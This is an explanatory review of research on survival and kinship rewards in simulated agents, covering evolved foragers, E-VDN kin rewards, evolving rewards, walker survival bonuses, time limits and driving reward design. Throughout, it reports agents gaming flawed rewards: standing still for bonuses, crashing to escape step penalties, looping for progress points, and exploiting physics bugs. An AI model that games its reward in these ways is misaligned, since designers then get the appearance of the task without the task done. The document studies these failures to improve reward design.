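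A longer trial would reveal the problem in this example, but the population still could not grow until it had eaten too much, because most evolutionary programs also fix the number of agents. Hamon and colleagues argue that the booms and crashes, and the shift towards sustainable foraging after food became scarce, could not have appeared under this kind of training. Resets would also have hidden the three collapses by supplying new food and new agents.

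Resets are useful because they give each agent the same amount of time, which makes scores easier to compare. They also let an experimenter try again when a whole generation fails, whereas in a continuous world the experiment ends if the population dies out.

### Herbivores and carnivores that needed tuning

A 2025 predator-prey simulation shows which failures a fitness score can cause and which come from the simulated world. In *Evolving Neural Agents in Simulated Ecosystems*, Ćetković, Tošić and Vake used NEAT to evolve herbivores that eat plants and carnivores that eat meat. They describe the environment as having no predefined goals, but their program used a fitness score and reset the world after every generation. The score rewarded survival at first, and later versions also rewarded eating and gave carnivores credit for attacking.

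Herbivores developed stable ways of finding food over 800 generations. Before that, and in other versions of the world, the researchers ran into several problems:

| What the agents did | What the researchers blamed |
|---|---|
| Flickered back and forth near food | A poorly designed fitness score |
| Went to remembered places instead of looking for food | Food that always appeared in the same spots |
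| Stood idle | A health input with no upper limit |
| Wandered aimlessly after their neighbours died | Starting too close together, combined with rewards for eating |

Removing the score might have stopped the flickering, but agents would still have had a reason to memorise fixed food locations, because an agent that goes straight to the food saves energy even if it can't find food anywhere else. The researchers found that unpredictable food made agents search more generally, although too much unpredictability made it hard for them to learn anything.

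Ćetković and colleagues also tried to reuse what herbivores had learned. Carnivores that started from herbivore networks learned to eat meat in just 200 generations, but they could no longer feed as herbivores when the researchers switched them back. The researchers then evolved both types separately before putting them together. Herbivores still attacked at first, although they got no reward for it.

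When the two types evolved together, their fitness and lifespans rose and fell without either type gaining a permanent advantage. The researchers interpret this as a balance between predators and prey, but they reset the world each generation, so they could not test whether that balance would have lasted. Carnivores attacked more often in the larger of two worlds, but the researchers had also given them a greater incentive to attack there, so the world's size may not explain the difference.

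### Exploitable rules without a score

DeepMind places unexpected solutions on a spectrum from desirable to undesirable, depending on how well the designer specified the task, and adds that nobody has an objective way to tell the two apart. Telling them apart is harder in a world with no stated task. Yaeger's cannibals and Ray's parasites both lived off their neighbours, but Yaeger corrected the energy rule that had helped his cannibals, whereas Ray had hoped for surprises like the parasites.

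Dharna and colleagues distinguish between gaming a training signal and breaking the limits that a designer meant the environment to impose. Removing the score can prevent only the first. Selection still favours whatever leaves more descendants under the rules as written, including rules that let agents reproduce without using energy or that always test them on the same inputs.

The published rules for Hamon and colleagues' forager world also do not account for a newborn's energy. Each newborn starts with a full store of 3 units, but the rules do not mention taking any energy from its parent. In the earlier calculation, a parent needed to eat about 11 items to produce four offspring, but those offspring start with 12 units between them. The agents can't eat one another, so a parent can't recover this energy as PolyWorld's cannibals did.

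The free energy may still affect the whole population. A newborn that finds no food has enough energy for 120 steps, and dies only after another 200 steps below zero. Agents born at the peak of a boom can therefore outlast the food by up to 320 steps and eat much of what grows in the meantime, which could make the crash worse. Hamon and colleagues did not test this, but giving each newborn a share of its parent's energy, as Yaeger did, would show whether the free energy contributed to the three collapses.

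## Agents rewarded for the survival of their descendants

A reinforcement learner can improve its foraging within a single life, but only if it is rewarded for foraging. An agent rewarded only for staying alive has no incentive to produce young or feed them. Selection, however, favours agents that leave surviving descendants. To combine learning with selection, researchers have let the reward evolve, calculated it from the number of living relatives, or let parents revise it for their offspring.

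### Goals set by evolution

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, combined learning and evolution in a simulated world. Each agent had two small neural networks. The action network chose what to do, and learning changed its weights during the agent's life. The evaluation network turned what the agent sensed into one number for how good its situation was. Agents inherited this second network and could not change it. It supplied the reward:

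reward = evaluation now − evaluation one step earlier

If the output of an agent's evaluation network rises from 0.4 to 0.6 as the agent moves towards a plant, learning makes that move more likely. An agent whose network gives high values to being near carnivores learns to approach them and probably dies young, so selection tends to remove such networks. Batali and Grundy (1996) argue in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that any such evaluation must evolve along with the behaviours it evaluates.

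Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together did better than either alone, but they published no statistical tests and few of their settings. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulated world and ran 4,000 trials of each version. Each trial ended when the population died out or after 2,000 steps, whichever came first.

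| Type of agent | Average survival of the population, in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Combining evolution and learning again worked best, but agents lasted only about 60 steps longer than with learning alone. Agents that evolved without learning did worse than agents that moved randomly, perhaps because the trials were too short for selection to have much effect. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable rules, agents that only learned lasted 1,149 steps, so the type of controller made more difference than evolution did.

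### A reward for copies of genes

Abrantes and colleagues object that evolving a reward takes a lot of computation, because testing each candidate requires a lifetime of learning. The right reward also changes as an agent's neighbours learn new behaviour. They propose calculating a reward directly from evolutionary success instead. The calculation requires the genes of every agent in the world, which no animal could know, so they describe the reward as "given by God" and possible only in a simulation.

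Each agent carries N genes, represented by whole numbers. The kinship between two agents is the share of these that match:

k(i, j) = number of matching genes / N

An agent has a kinship of 1 with itself and with an exact copy. If two agents have 32 genes each and 16 of them match, their kinship is 0.5. K(t), a weighted count of an agent's relatives, is the sum of its kinship with every agent alive at step t, including itself.

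While the agent lives, its reward at each step is the value of K at the next step. If it is dead by step T, it gets one final reward for everything that happens afterwards:

final reward = K(T) + γK(T + 1) + γ²K(T + 2) + …

In the return, the final reward comes after T − 1 ordinary rewards, so discounting multiplies it by γ to the power T − 1. The terms then continue the series without a gap:

G = K(1) + γK(2) + γ²K(3) + γ³K(4) + …

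The agent's rewards are calculated the same way whether it is alive or dead. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that dies loses all its future rewards. Here, its death only lowers the count by 1 at each step it would otherwise have lived, as the death of an identical copy would. An agent can therefore increase its total reward by dying if its death keeps enough relatives alive.

### The last food

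Suppose an old agent, its two offspring and an unrelated agent are all about to starve, and the old agent is standing next to the last food. If it eats, it lives for 10 more steps and its offspring die at once. If it leaves the food, it dies at once. There is then a 60% chance that the offspring get the food and live for 25 steps, because new food will have grown by the time they finish it. Otherwise the unrelated agent gets there first and the offspring starve.

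The stranger has a kinship of 0, so its survival earns nothing. With two parents, each offspring has a kinship of 0.5 with the agent. With γ = 0.9, the two choices are worth

eating: (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / (1 − 0.9) = 6.5

leaving: 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5) × (1 − 0.9²⁵) / (1 − 0.9) = 5.6

The agent should eat. But the answer depends on how much the reward discounts the future and how closely related the offspring are:

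| Reward | Value of eating | Value of leaving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship 0.5, γ = 0.9 | 6.5 | 5.6 | Eat |
| Kinship 0.5, γ = 0.99 | 9.6 | 13.3 | Leave |
| Kinship 1, γ = 0.9 | 6.5 | 11.1 | Leave |
| Own survival only, γ = 0.9 | 6.5 | 0 | Eat |

The whole value of leaving comes from the final reward, since the agent is dead before any of the benefits arrive.

### Learning from relatives

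An agent has to learn from its own death before the fate of its descendants is known, so Abrantes and colleagues use the value estimates of its surviving relatives. Their algorithm, Evolutionary Value-Decomposition Networks (E-VDN), is a form of Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the return from each possible action. It builds on a method for teams that estimates the value of a team's actions by adding up its members' estimates.

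E-VDN replaces the team with a family and the sum with an average. If q(j) is the estimate made by agent j's network, the estimate for agent i's family is

Q(i) = [k(i, 1)q(1) + k(i, 2)q(2) + …] / [k(i, 1) + k(i, 2) + …]

An average suits families because births and deaths keep changing their size. Training repeats these steps:

1. Each agent chooses the action with the highest estimated value, apart from occasional random actions.
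2. The program moves the world forward one step and counts each agent's living relatives.
3. For each surviving agent, the program calculates a target, which is the reward plus γ times the best value the family now expects.
4. For an agent that has just died, the target is the average estimate of its surviving relatives, weighted by kinship. If it has none, the target is zero.
5. The program adjusts the networks' weights to bring the family's earlier estimate closer to the target.

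Without the shortcut in step 4, the program would have to keep simulating the world after each death to find the final reward. In a world that can feed 100 agents, with γ = 0.9, it would need 88 more steps to get within 0.1 of the correct value.

The shortcut works for exact copies, because they all count the same relatives. It is less accurate for partial relatives. If the offspring in the food example have the same two parents, each counts itself as 1 and its sibling as about 0.5, which makes 1.5 per step, but the dead parent's own count is only 1. With γ = 0.9, the shortcut raises the value of leaving the food from 5.6 to 8.4, so the agent would sacrifice itself even though eating is better under the exact reward.

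### Four eras of family life

Abrantes and colleagues first tested the method in a world where agents reproduce by copying themselves. Five founders with different genes start on a grid of 50 by 50 tiles. Each agent has a single gene, so its kinship with any other agent is either 1 or 0. Genes do not mutate.

An agent uses one unit of food per step and can live for 50 steps. Between the ages of 5 and 40, it can reproduce when it has more than 20 units, and it gives 10 of them to its offspring. It can also attack a neighbour. Two hits kill the neighbour, and the attacker gets half of the victim's food.

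The agents' behaviour went through four stages, which the researchers call eras:

- **Survival.** The agents learned to stay alive and attacked everyone they met, which paid off because nearly everyone they met was a stranger.
- **Reproduction.** They gathered enough food to reproduce. Relatives now met more often, and the attacks continued, so violence within families reached its peak and lifespans fell.
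- **Kin recognition.** They stopped attacking relatives as often but still attacked strangers. Lifespans reached their highest point.
- **Self-sacrifice.** Old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them. Lifespans fell again, but the population grew.

The last stage is surprising because eating a relative wastes half of its food. An old agent with 8 units could live on them for 8 steps, but a young agent that eats it gets only 4 units. Those 4 units may still be enough for the young agent to reproduce, and the old agent no longer takes food from the map.

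One test blocked all attacks between members of one family to check whether eating relatives benefited the family. In the fourth era, this made the family smaller in the long run. In earlier eras it had the opposite effect, so the agents had to learn when eating a relative was worthwhile. In PolyWorld, cannibals ate newborns, and parents lost no energy by producing them. Here, the young eat the old, and parents give up resources to produce offspring.

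The published history of the four eras comes from agents trained on a different reward, which counted the food that relatives collected. This gave faster feedback than rewarding survival, because a family that forages badly takes a while to lose members. The same eras appeared with the original reward, but less smoothly. Some families learned much faster than others, and the slower ones twice disrupted the whole population when they caught up.

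In a second world, agents had 32 genes and needed a partner to reproduce. Finding one was dangerous because the founders were all strangers, and strangers often attacked. The agents still became better at keeping the founders' genes in the population, and they seemed to gather in one region of the map when ready to mate.

### Against an evolutionary optimiser

Abrantes and colleagues compared E-VDN with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that samples sets of network weights from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts the distribution towards the sets that score best. They gave each method 20 processors. Because CMA-ES's computing time grows with the square of the number of weights, they used a network with 23,616 weights instead of the 244,288 in their main network. The larger network would have taken CMA-ES about 107 times as long.

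E-VDN produced larger populations than CMA-ES, with more births and longer lives. The researchers then put the two best families from each method into the same world and ran it 90 times. The CMA-ES families consistently died out quickly.

The CMA-ES families had learned to travel diagonally across the map in a line, which let them reach each tile when its food had fully regrown. This worked well when only one family was left but failed against E-VDN families, much as the solo racing drivers did badly against a rival.

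E-VDN's agents were better competitors in the contests, but not necessarily because of their reward. CMA-ES was not designed for environments where other agents are also learning. In addition, CMA-ES's later fitness score counted only the family members alive after 500 steps, while E-VDN's reward counted relatives at every step. The researchers did not train the same learning algorithm to maximize only an agent's own survival, a comparison that would have separated the effect of counting relatives from the advantages of reinforcement learning.

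### Parents that revise the reward

The kinship reward stays fixed, though the behaviour that earns it can change. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) changes the reward itself, using RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation). Its simulated creatures, called Ents, eat plants, process fruit, exchange goods and mate. An Ent can live for 200 seconds of simulated time and must touch a partner to reproduce. All Ents use the same neural network, which keeps learning throughout the simulation.

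At each step, an Ent's reward is

R = 0.3 × food eaten + 1 × offspring − 1 × pain + 0.3 × coins gained + smaller rewards for three other goods

Pain includes being bitten and dying early. RULE can change every number in the formula except the one for pain. An Ent inherits these numbers from its mother, along with the amount of each type of reward expected by each age. When the Ent becomes a mother, it compares what it has collected with those expected amounts. If it has collected more reward from coins than expected, for example, it passes on a slightly higher reward for coins and a higher expectation. If it has collected less, it lowers both.

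The usefulness of coins affects the coin reward only through which Ents reproduce. Suppose that Ents that collect fewer coins have more time to eat and mate, so that three of every four births are to mothers who collected fewer than expected. The coin reward then rises by 0.0114 in one of the four offspring and falls by the same amount in the other three, for an average fall of 0.0057.

Coins were useless, but the starting reward had taught the Ents to collect them. This did little harm when 10 coins fell every 10 seconds. When a constant 50 or more fell in that time, the Ents spent so long collecting coins that they starved or failed to reproduce, and the population always died out. Bailey then raised the rate steadily to either 107 or 150 coins after 10,000 seconds. No run could restart after an extinction.

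| What could change | Survived the slower increase | Survived the faster increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Genes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour and genes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour and rewards | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Behaviour, rewards and genes | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Populations that learned from a fixed reward lasted about 60% longer than those that did not learn, but they still died out because the reward continued to favour coins. With RULE, the coin reward fell from 0.3 to about 0.04. Ents still picked up nearby coins but no longer neglected food or mating to do so.

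In the last row, the genes controlled the Ents' bodies, including their size and lifespan. When coins increased slowly, one population shown in detail evolved into many small, short-lived Ents that could collect nearly all the coins without dying out. When coins increased quickly, every population died out. Bailey suggests that harmful genetic variation reduced the populations before RULE could change the reward.

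In other tests, he made the coins beneficial or harmful. When each coin gave energy and made reproduction more likely, the reward for coins rose to its maximum of 1 in all 12 runs, and the reward for food fell. The reward for coins also rose to 1 when the Ents started with almost no coin reward and had never seen a coin. Useless coins introduced in the same way stayed unrewarded.

Nine of 12 populations survived weakly poisonous coins, but none of 12 survived strongly poisonous ones. Bailey's explanation is that the faster increase in the second case left the populations too little time to adapt. But these coins were also more poisonous, so the results don't show how much the speed of the increase mattered.

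RULE can only adjust rewards that the designer has already included. The designer also decides how much each birth changes them, and if the changes are too large, the rewards reach their highest or lowest possible values. Changing the reward also can't correct a mistake in the physics. Early in the project, a sign error made movement produce energy, and the Ents learned to race backwards in tight circles instead of eating.

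### How much of natural selection the reward captures

Abrantes and colleagues claim that their reward is always aligned with fitness, though "not guaranteed to be optimally aligned." This depends on what counts as fitness. They define evolution as a change in how frequent different genes are in a population, but their reward counts copies, whatever happens to everyone else's. Suppose that a family and its rivals each have 10 members and the family can choose between two strategies:

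| | Family members | Rivals | Family's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the food | 12 | 30 | 29% |
| Drive the rivals away | 10 | 5 | 67% |

The reward favours sharing, because 12 is more than 10, but the family's genes become more common if it drives the rivals away. When food is scarce, the two measures will often favour the same behaviour, since a family can grow only by taking food that its rivals would have eaten. They can still favour different behaviour whenever harming a rival also harms the family.

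The designer also chooses the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a relative alive 50 steps (a full lifespan) from now counts for only 0.6% as much as one alive at the next step. Selection doesn't discount the future this way, so a family that does well for 50 steps by ruining its food supply may earn a high reward and then die out.

Unlike genes in nature, the genes in these worlds are labels that determine which agents count as family, and they do not encode the policy. In the world with two parents, every agent uses the same network, so a gene can spread without changing how its carriers behave. The program trains the network on the experience of agents that died childless as well as those with many descendants.

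RULE has a similar gap between inheritance and behaviour. An Ent inherits its mother's reward for coins, but it shares its network with every other Ent and does not observe its own reward. A mother who passes on a lower coin reward therefore slightly changes the rewards that train the whole population, rather than directly making her own offspring less interested in coins. Ackley and Littman's method comes closest to natural selection of those in this section, because each agent inherits the goals that guide its own learning.

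E-VDN therefore optimizes one model of kin selection, in which the designer chooses what counts as kinship and how far into the future the reward extends. The model can still be useful because it produced kin recognition and self-sacrifice without directly rewarding either, and researchers can compare such behaviour with that of animals.

Even with perfect kinship and no fixed horizon, the model would need a rule for risk. Suppose a risky strategy either triples the whole family or wipes it out in each generation, with equal probability. The family's expected size grows by a factor of 1.5 per generation, compared with 1.2 under a safe strategy. Starting from one member, the expected sizes after ten generations are 57.7 and 6.2, so a reward based on expected size favours the risky strategy, even though the family has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving that long.

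Abrantes and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest rewarding the rate of growth instead:

reward = log[K(t + 1) / K(t)]

This reward falls without limit as a family shrinks towards zero, so no possible gain could justify risking the family's extinction. Testing the reward was left for future work.

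## How much staying alive should pay in walking and driving

Most simulated walkers and drivers don't reproduce, so their designers usually reward survival directly instead of counting descendants. The simplest way is a survival bonus, a fixed reward for each time step in which the agent has not failed. A walker may never learn to balance without this bonus, but it may learn only to balance if the bonus is too large.

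### Three bonuses for a walker

*Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) tested three sizes of bonus for staying alive on Walker2D, a standard task in which a simulated two-legged figure learns to move forward. The figure earns reward for its forward speed and loses some for effort, unnecessary collisions and bending its joints close to their limits. It also receives the bonus at every step until it falls. A run ends when the figure falls or after 1,000 steps, about 17 seconds.

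The reinforcement learner was TD3, which trains two kinds of neural network. The actor chooses the forces at the joints, and the critic estimates the return from each action. After a step, the critic moves its estimate towards

target = reward + γ × estimated return from the next state

and the actor shifts towards actions that the critic rates more highly. If the figure falls, no return follows, so the target is only the reward. The discount factor γ was 0.99.

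Reda and colleagues trained the figure ten times each with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, but left the bonus out of the test scores. Otherwise, a figure trained with a bonus of 5 could have scored 5,000 points just by staying upright. The usual bonus of 1 gave by far the best test scores. With no bonus, the figure had trouble discovering a basic gait and tended to fall forward. With a bonus of 5, it learned to balance but never took a step, because it neglected the other parts of the reward.

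Without a survival bonus, an untrained walking agent has an incentive to fall forward, because it earns some reward for speed on the way down and none for standing still. The bonus rewards it for each extra time step it stays upright, even before it can walk.

The way the policy controls the body also matters. In another experiment, the policy set target angles for the joints and a simple controller supplied the forces. Fixed target angles were then enough to keep the figure standing, so it got stuck in that pose more easily. The researchers solved this by starting the figure in a wide range of poses, then returning to the normal start once it had learned a basic gait. They used a single algorithm for these tests and warn that other algorithms may respond differently.

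### When standing still earns more

An invented example shows why a large bonus favours standing. Suppose that a walker can stand forever without falling. If it walks, it earns 1 more per step but has a 1% chance of falling at each step. With a bonus of b, standing is worth

b / (1 − 0.99) = 100b

A reward for walking counts only if the walker is still upright to collect it, so the chance of staying upright multiplies the discount factor: 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. Walking is therefore worth

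(b + 1) / (1 − 0.9801) ≈ 50.25(b + 1)

| Bonus | Value of standing | Value of walking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.25 | Walk |
| 1 | 100 | 100.5 | Walk, just |
| 5 | 500 | 301.5 | Stand |

The two choices are equally good when b is about 1.01. This explains why the figure stood still with a bonus of 5, but not why it failed without a bonus, when walking is clearly the better choice. The learner without a bonus had trouble discovering how to walk, and the table compares only behaviours the walker has already mastered.

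The break-even bonus depends on how often the walker falls. If q is the chance of falling at each step, it is

b = (1 − γ) / (γq)

| Chance of falling per step | Largest bonus at which walking is as good as standing |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.20 |
| 1% | 1.01 |
| 0.1% | 10.1 |

A small bonus for staying alive should therefore be enough to make a clumsy walker stand still, though it would take a much larger one to stop a skilled walker. This makes the bonus hard to set, because it is most useful early in training, when the walker is clumsiest. In practice, untrained walkers can't stand safely either, which may be why a bonus of 1 did not leave them stuck standing still in Walker2D.

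### When ending the run earns more

Designers often penalize an agent for each step so that it will finish quickly. If the penalty is 0.1 per step and γ is 0.99, the discounted penalties for living indefinitely add up to 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10. If the penalty for a crash is only 5, an agent with no reachable goal does better by crashing at once.

The same thing can happen when the agent can reach its goal. If arriving only ends the charges, the charges for a trip of n steps total 10 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ). This exceeds the crash penalty of 5 from 69 steps onwards, so the agent should crash unless its goal is fewer than 69 steps away. A penalty above 10 would make crashing the worse choice at any distance.

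*Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) takes into account how a run is likely to end when it chooses the sign of its rewards. It kept every reward negative in a landing task, where the end of a run generally meant success. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) instead proposes giving the learner a deliberately low estimate of what follows the end of a run, whatever the rewards are. It also describes adding a constant to every reward as leaving the best policy unchanged, which holds if every run lasts equally long. If agents can end their runs early, a positive constant is a survival bonus and can change the best policy, as it did for the walker.

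A bias of this kind can also appear when the program learns the reward from examples. In adversarial imitation learning, a learner tries to copy an expert, and a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert. The learner's reward rises with D. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examined two common formulas for that reward. The formula −log(1 − D) is never negative, so it acts as a hidden survival bonus, while log D is never positive, so it acts as a penalty for every step. Both biases arise because the algorithms implicitly assign zero reward to everything after the end of a run.

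In their example, an expert goes from a first place to a second and then to the goal. The learner can copy this, or go back from the second place to the first once before finishing. With the positive formula, the first move earns 0.3, the final move earns 0.477, and the move back earns about 0 because the expert never makes it. With γ = 0.99, copying the expert is worth 0.77. The detour is worth 1.06, because the learner collects the reward for the first move twice.

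Negative rewards can fail when several events can end a run. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested agents in small grid worlds. In one, an agent had to open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ended the run even if the red one was still closed. In worlds like this, where a run could end before the task was done, agents trained with negative rewards learned poor policies.

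Kostrikov and colleagues suggest learning a reward for the state after a run ends, so that the discriminator's output reflects whether the expert would have ended it. Jena and colleagues object that this may not separate success from failure when both lead to the same final state. They prefer the reward log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when an action looks like the expert's and negative when it doesn't. If an agent goes in circles, its penalties for the wrong moves then cancel its rewards for the right ones.

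Their calculation shows that, with an ideal discriminator, copying the expert brings the most reward. But a beginner that can't yet copy the expert may avoid the most negative reward by ending the run. Kostrikov and colleagues had already described this problem with the same formula. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the learner, so most rewards are negative and the learner often ends its runs early. The grid-world results favour the formula in those tasks, but each is an average of only three runs.

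Such a bias can also make an algorithm look better than it is. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes a pair of tests for this. The agent can move back and forth between two states or leave for a third, which ends the run. The reward for each step is +1 in one test and -1 in the other. An algorithm that tends to end runs early does well in the second test and badly in the first.

### Death and the time limit

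A fall ends a run because the walker has failed, but a time limit may end it only so the researcher can start a new one. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows the effects of treating both endings as failures during training.

Suppose a walker receives a reward of 1 per step and never falls. With γ = 0.99, its return is 100. On most steps, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, but on the last step before the time limit it is 1. If the walker's observations don't include the time left, the two situations can look identical, and the learner averages the two conflicting targets.

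If the time limit isn't part of the task, the program should still add the estimated future return when time runs out, and leave it out only after a fall. Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper, a one-legged figure, this way in runs of 200 steps. It learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours. Reda and colleagues found that the same correction helped TD3, especially with figures that often reached the time limit.

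If the time limit is part of the task, the agent should be given the time remaining as an input. A Hopper with this input learned to throw itself forward at the end, when falling could no longer reduce its future reward. Another Hopper, trained without this input and without discounting, stayed in place and collected its bonus for staying alive.

Remaining time also affects how much risk a driver should take. In another task from the same paper, a car is in a queue 9 places from its exit. At each step, staying in the queue gives it a 50% chance of moving up one place, while overtaking gives it an 80% chance but also a 10% chance of a crash that ends the run. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit.

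| Time available | Arrives by always queuing | Arrives by always overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| 9 steps | 0.2% | 13% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 35% |

With only 9 steps left, overtaking is much better than queuing, even though it usually fails, because a crash only loses the car a reward that it probably would not have reached in time. Drivers that were given the remaining time learned to adjust their risk to it, while the others learned a fixed mixture of queuing and overtaking for each position.

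### Two agents that left each other alone

Rewarding agents for staying alive can also remove their reason to compete. In *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, Fanti (2023) put two agents in a walled room with a safe zone that moved and shrank until it vanished. Agents steadily lost health while outside the zone. Both agents could pick up items that restored health and attack each other at close range. The shrinking zone was supposed to make them fight for space.

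Fanti tested three reward schemes:

| Scheme | Each step alive | Each step dead | Killing the opponent | Dying | Run ends when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low competition | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Both are dead |
| Medium competition | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | One is left |
| High competition | 1 | −1 | 100 | −100 | One is left |

After 10 million training steps, agents under all three schemes followed the safe zone and collected health items, though unreliably under the high scheme. Under the medium scheme, agents learned not to hit each other. Killing the opponent would have ended the run and stopped the killer's rewards. The penalty for being dead was also tiny because the run ended almost immediately after a death, so an agent gained very little by outliving its opponent.

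The high scheme produced mixed results. In some runs, one agent killed the other early and both earned little. In others, the agents did not interact at all, and they died with high rewards after the vanishing zone forced them outside. Dying there was not itself a failure, because death was eventually unavoidable, but the agents had earned those rewards without competing.

Fanti's explanation is that an agent could earn much more from a long life than the 100 points for a kill. This is true of the undiscounted total, but the agents trained with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, so even an endless life at 1 point per step was worth only 100 points, and a certain kill would have been at least as good.

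Risk can still make peace the better choice. If each agent wins half of its fights, a fight is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0. A peaceful life of n steps followed by death is worth about

100 − 200 × 0.99ⁿ

which is positive from 69 steps onwards. Raising only the reward for a kill would make fighting more attractive, and Fanti suggests this as one solution. The other is to drop that reward and make agents compete indirectly.

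The health items had a similar flaw. Health had no upper limit, so an item restored the same amount no matter when an agent used it. Agents always used items immediately instead of saving them or giving them away. Fanti suggests a maximum health level, which would give agents a reason to keep an item until they needed it.

### The crash rate that a reward allows

A driving reward has to weigh crashes against progress. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and closely studied the rewards in 10 of them. It compared three trips, assuming that people would prefer a car that arrives safely to one that stays parked, and one that stays parked to one that crashes halfway.

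Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the comparison. Seven gave more reward for crashing halfway than for staying parked. These are five of the nine, with estimated total rewards before discounting:

| Driving task | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| General driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| A roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving with a separate motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
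| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

In the CARLA task, the car earns 1 point per metre. If it crashes after 500 metres, it loses only about 2 points, so it keeps nearly all its points. In the third task, staying parked is penalized so heavily that crashing is the better option.

The last two reward functions rank the trips correctly. For these, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before driving became no better than staying parked. If p is the share of trips that succeed, the break-even point satisfies

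reward for parking = p × reward for arriving + (1 − p) × reward for crashing

At the intersection, the car loses 0.01 every 0.2 seconds, loses 10 if it crashes and gains 1 if it arrives. A successful crossing takes 4 seconds and earns 0.8 in total. Staying parked for the full 20 seconds costs 1. The break-even value is therefore

p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

or about five successful crossings for every crash. Each crossing is only about 20 metres long, and the crash adds half a crossing, so the car drives 0.11 kilometres per crash.

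Even this low standard depends on the time limit. In the same task, the limit was 60 seconds when other objects blocked the car's view. If nothing else changed, staying parked for that long would incur a penalty of 3, and the break-even distance would fall to about 0.05 kilometres. With a limit of more than 202 seconds, crashing halfway would earn more reward than staying parked.

For driving through a crowd, the break-even distance is 1.02 kilometres. The appendix gives the reward for a crash as −515.71, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. Including that part gives the −2,342 in the table and matches the published distance.

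Knox and colleagues compared these distances with police-reported crashes in the United States. None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest would allow a crash rate about 2,000 times their rough estimate for such drivers. One of the nine came from a racing video game, and they say the standards of real roads should not apply to it.

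These figures don't predict how often a trained car will crash. A car still gets the most reward for arriving safely under all nine reward functions, so a good learner may crash much less often than the break-even rate. The danger comes when a car can't drive well, because it may still get more reward for driving than for staying parked.

The crash comparison and the break-even rate are two of eight checks that Knox and colleagues recommend. Failing any of the first four in this table reveals a flaw, while the others are warnings:

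| Problem to look for | Example from driving |
|---|---|
| Extra rewards for a method of driving | A reward for staying in the middle of the track keeps a racing car off the best line |
| A worse trip earns more than a better one | A crash earns more than staying parked |
| The reward allows too much risk | Driving is worthwhile with one crash per kilometre |
| The learner can exploit a loophole | A car circles to collect progress points, like the boat in CoastRunners |
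| Something important is missing | A reward that ignores comfort allows harsh acceleration |
| Two terms count the same thing | Penalties for collisions and for repairs both count damage to the car |
| The designer adjusts the reward until training works | All eight research teams that described their process did this |
| The publication leaves out part of the task | Only one of ten papers fully gave the reward, discount factor, endings and step length |

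### What each remedy costs

Reducing the survival bonus makes standing still less rewarding, but an agent that is still learning to walk may need the bonus. A designer could start with a bonus large enough to help and reduce it once the agent can walk, but would then also have to tune the schedule for reducing it.

Penalties for crashes present the opposite problem, because a high penalty may teach a poor driver not to move at all. This is a reason not to demand human-level safety from the start. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better driver, or with a small penalty that gradually rises to its full value. To set the full value, they propose expressing every outcome in money, including comfort, since governments already put a value on reducing the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation used 11.6 million dollars per statistical life in 2020, but the designer would still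 have to price the other outcomes.

Another remedy is to give the survival bonus only while the agent makes progress. Standing still then brings no reward, but creeping may still bring more than walking. Suppose that the invented walker gets a bonus of 5 whenever it moves at a tenth of its normal speed or faster. If it can creep at that speed without falling, it also gets 0.1 per step for its movement, so creeping is worth 100 × 5.1 = 510, compared with 301.5 for walking. A higher minimum speed would prevent this, but would deny the bonus to agents early in training that can barely move.

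Average progress is also a flawed measure of driving. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and never starts the others. Both make the same average progress, but most passengers would rather have a trip cancelled than be left halfway.

A program can also end the run when a car stops. One of the reward functions that Knox and colleagues reviewed did this, with exceptions for cars behind an obstacle or at a red light. The designer has to list every good reason for stopping, or the car may learn to keep moving when it should wait. If most rewards are negative, the car can also avoid them by stopping to end the run.

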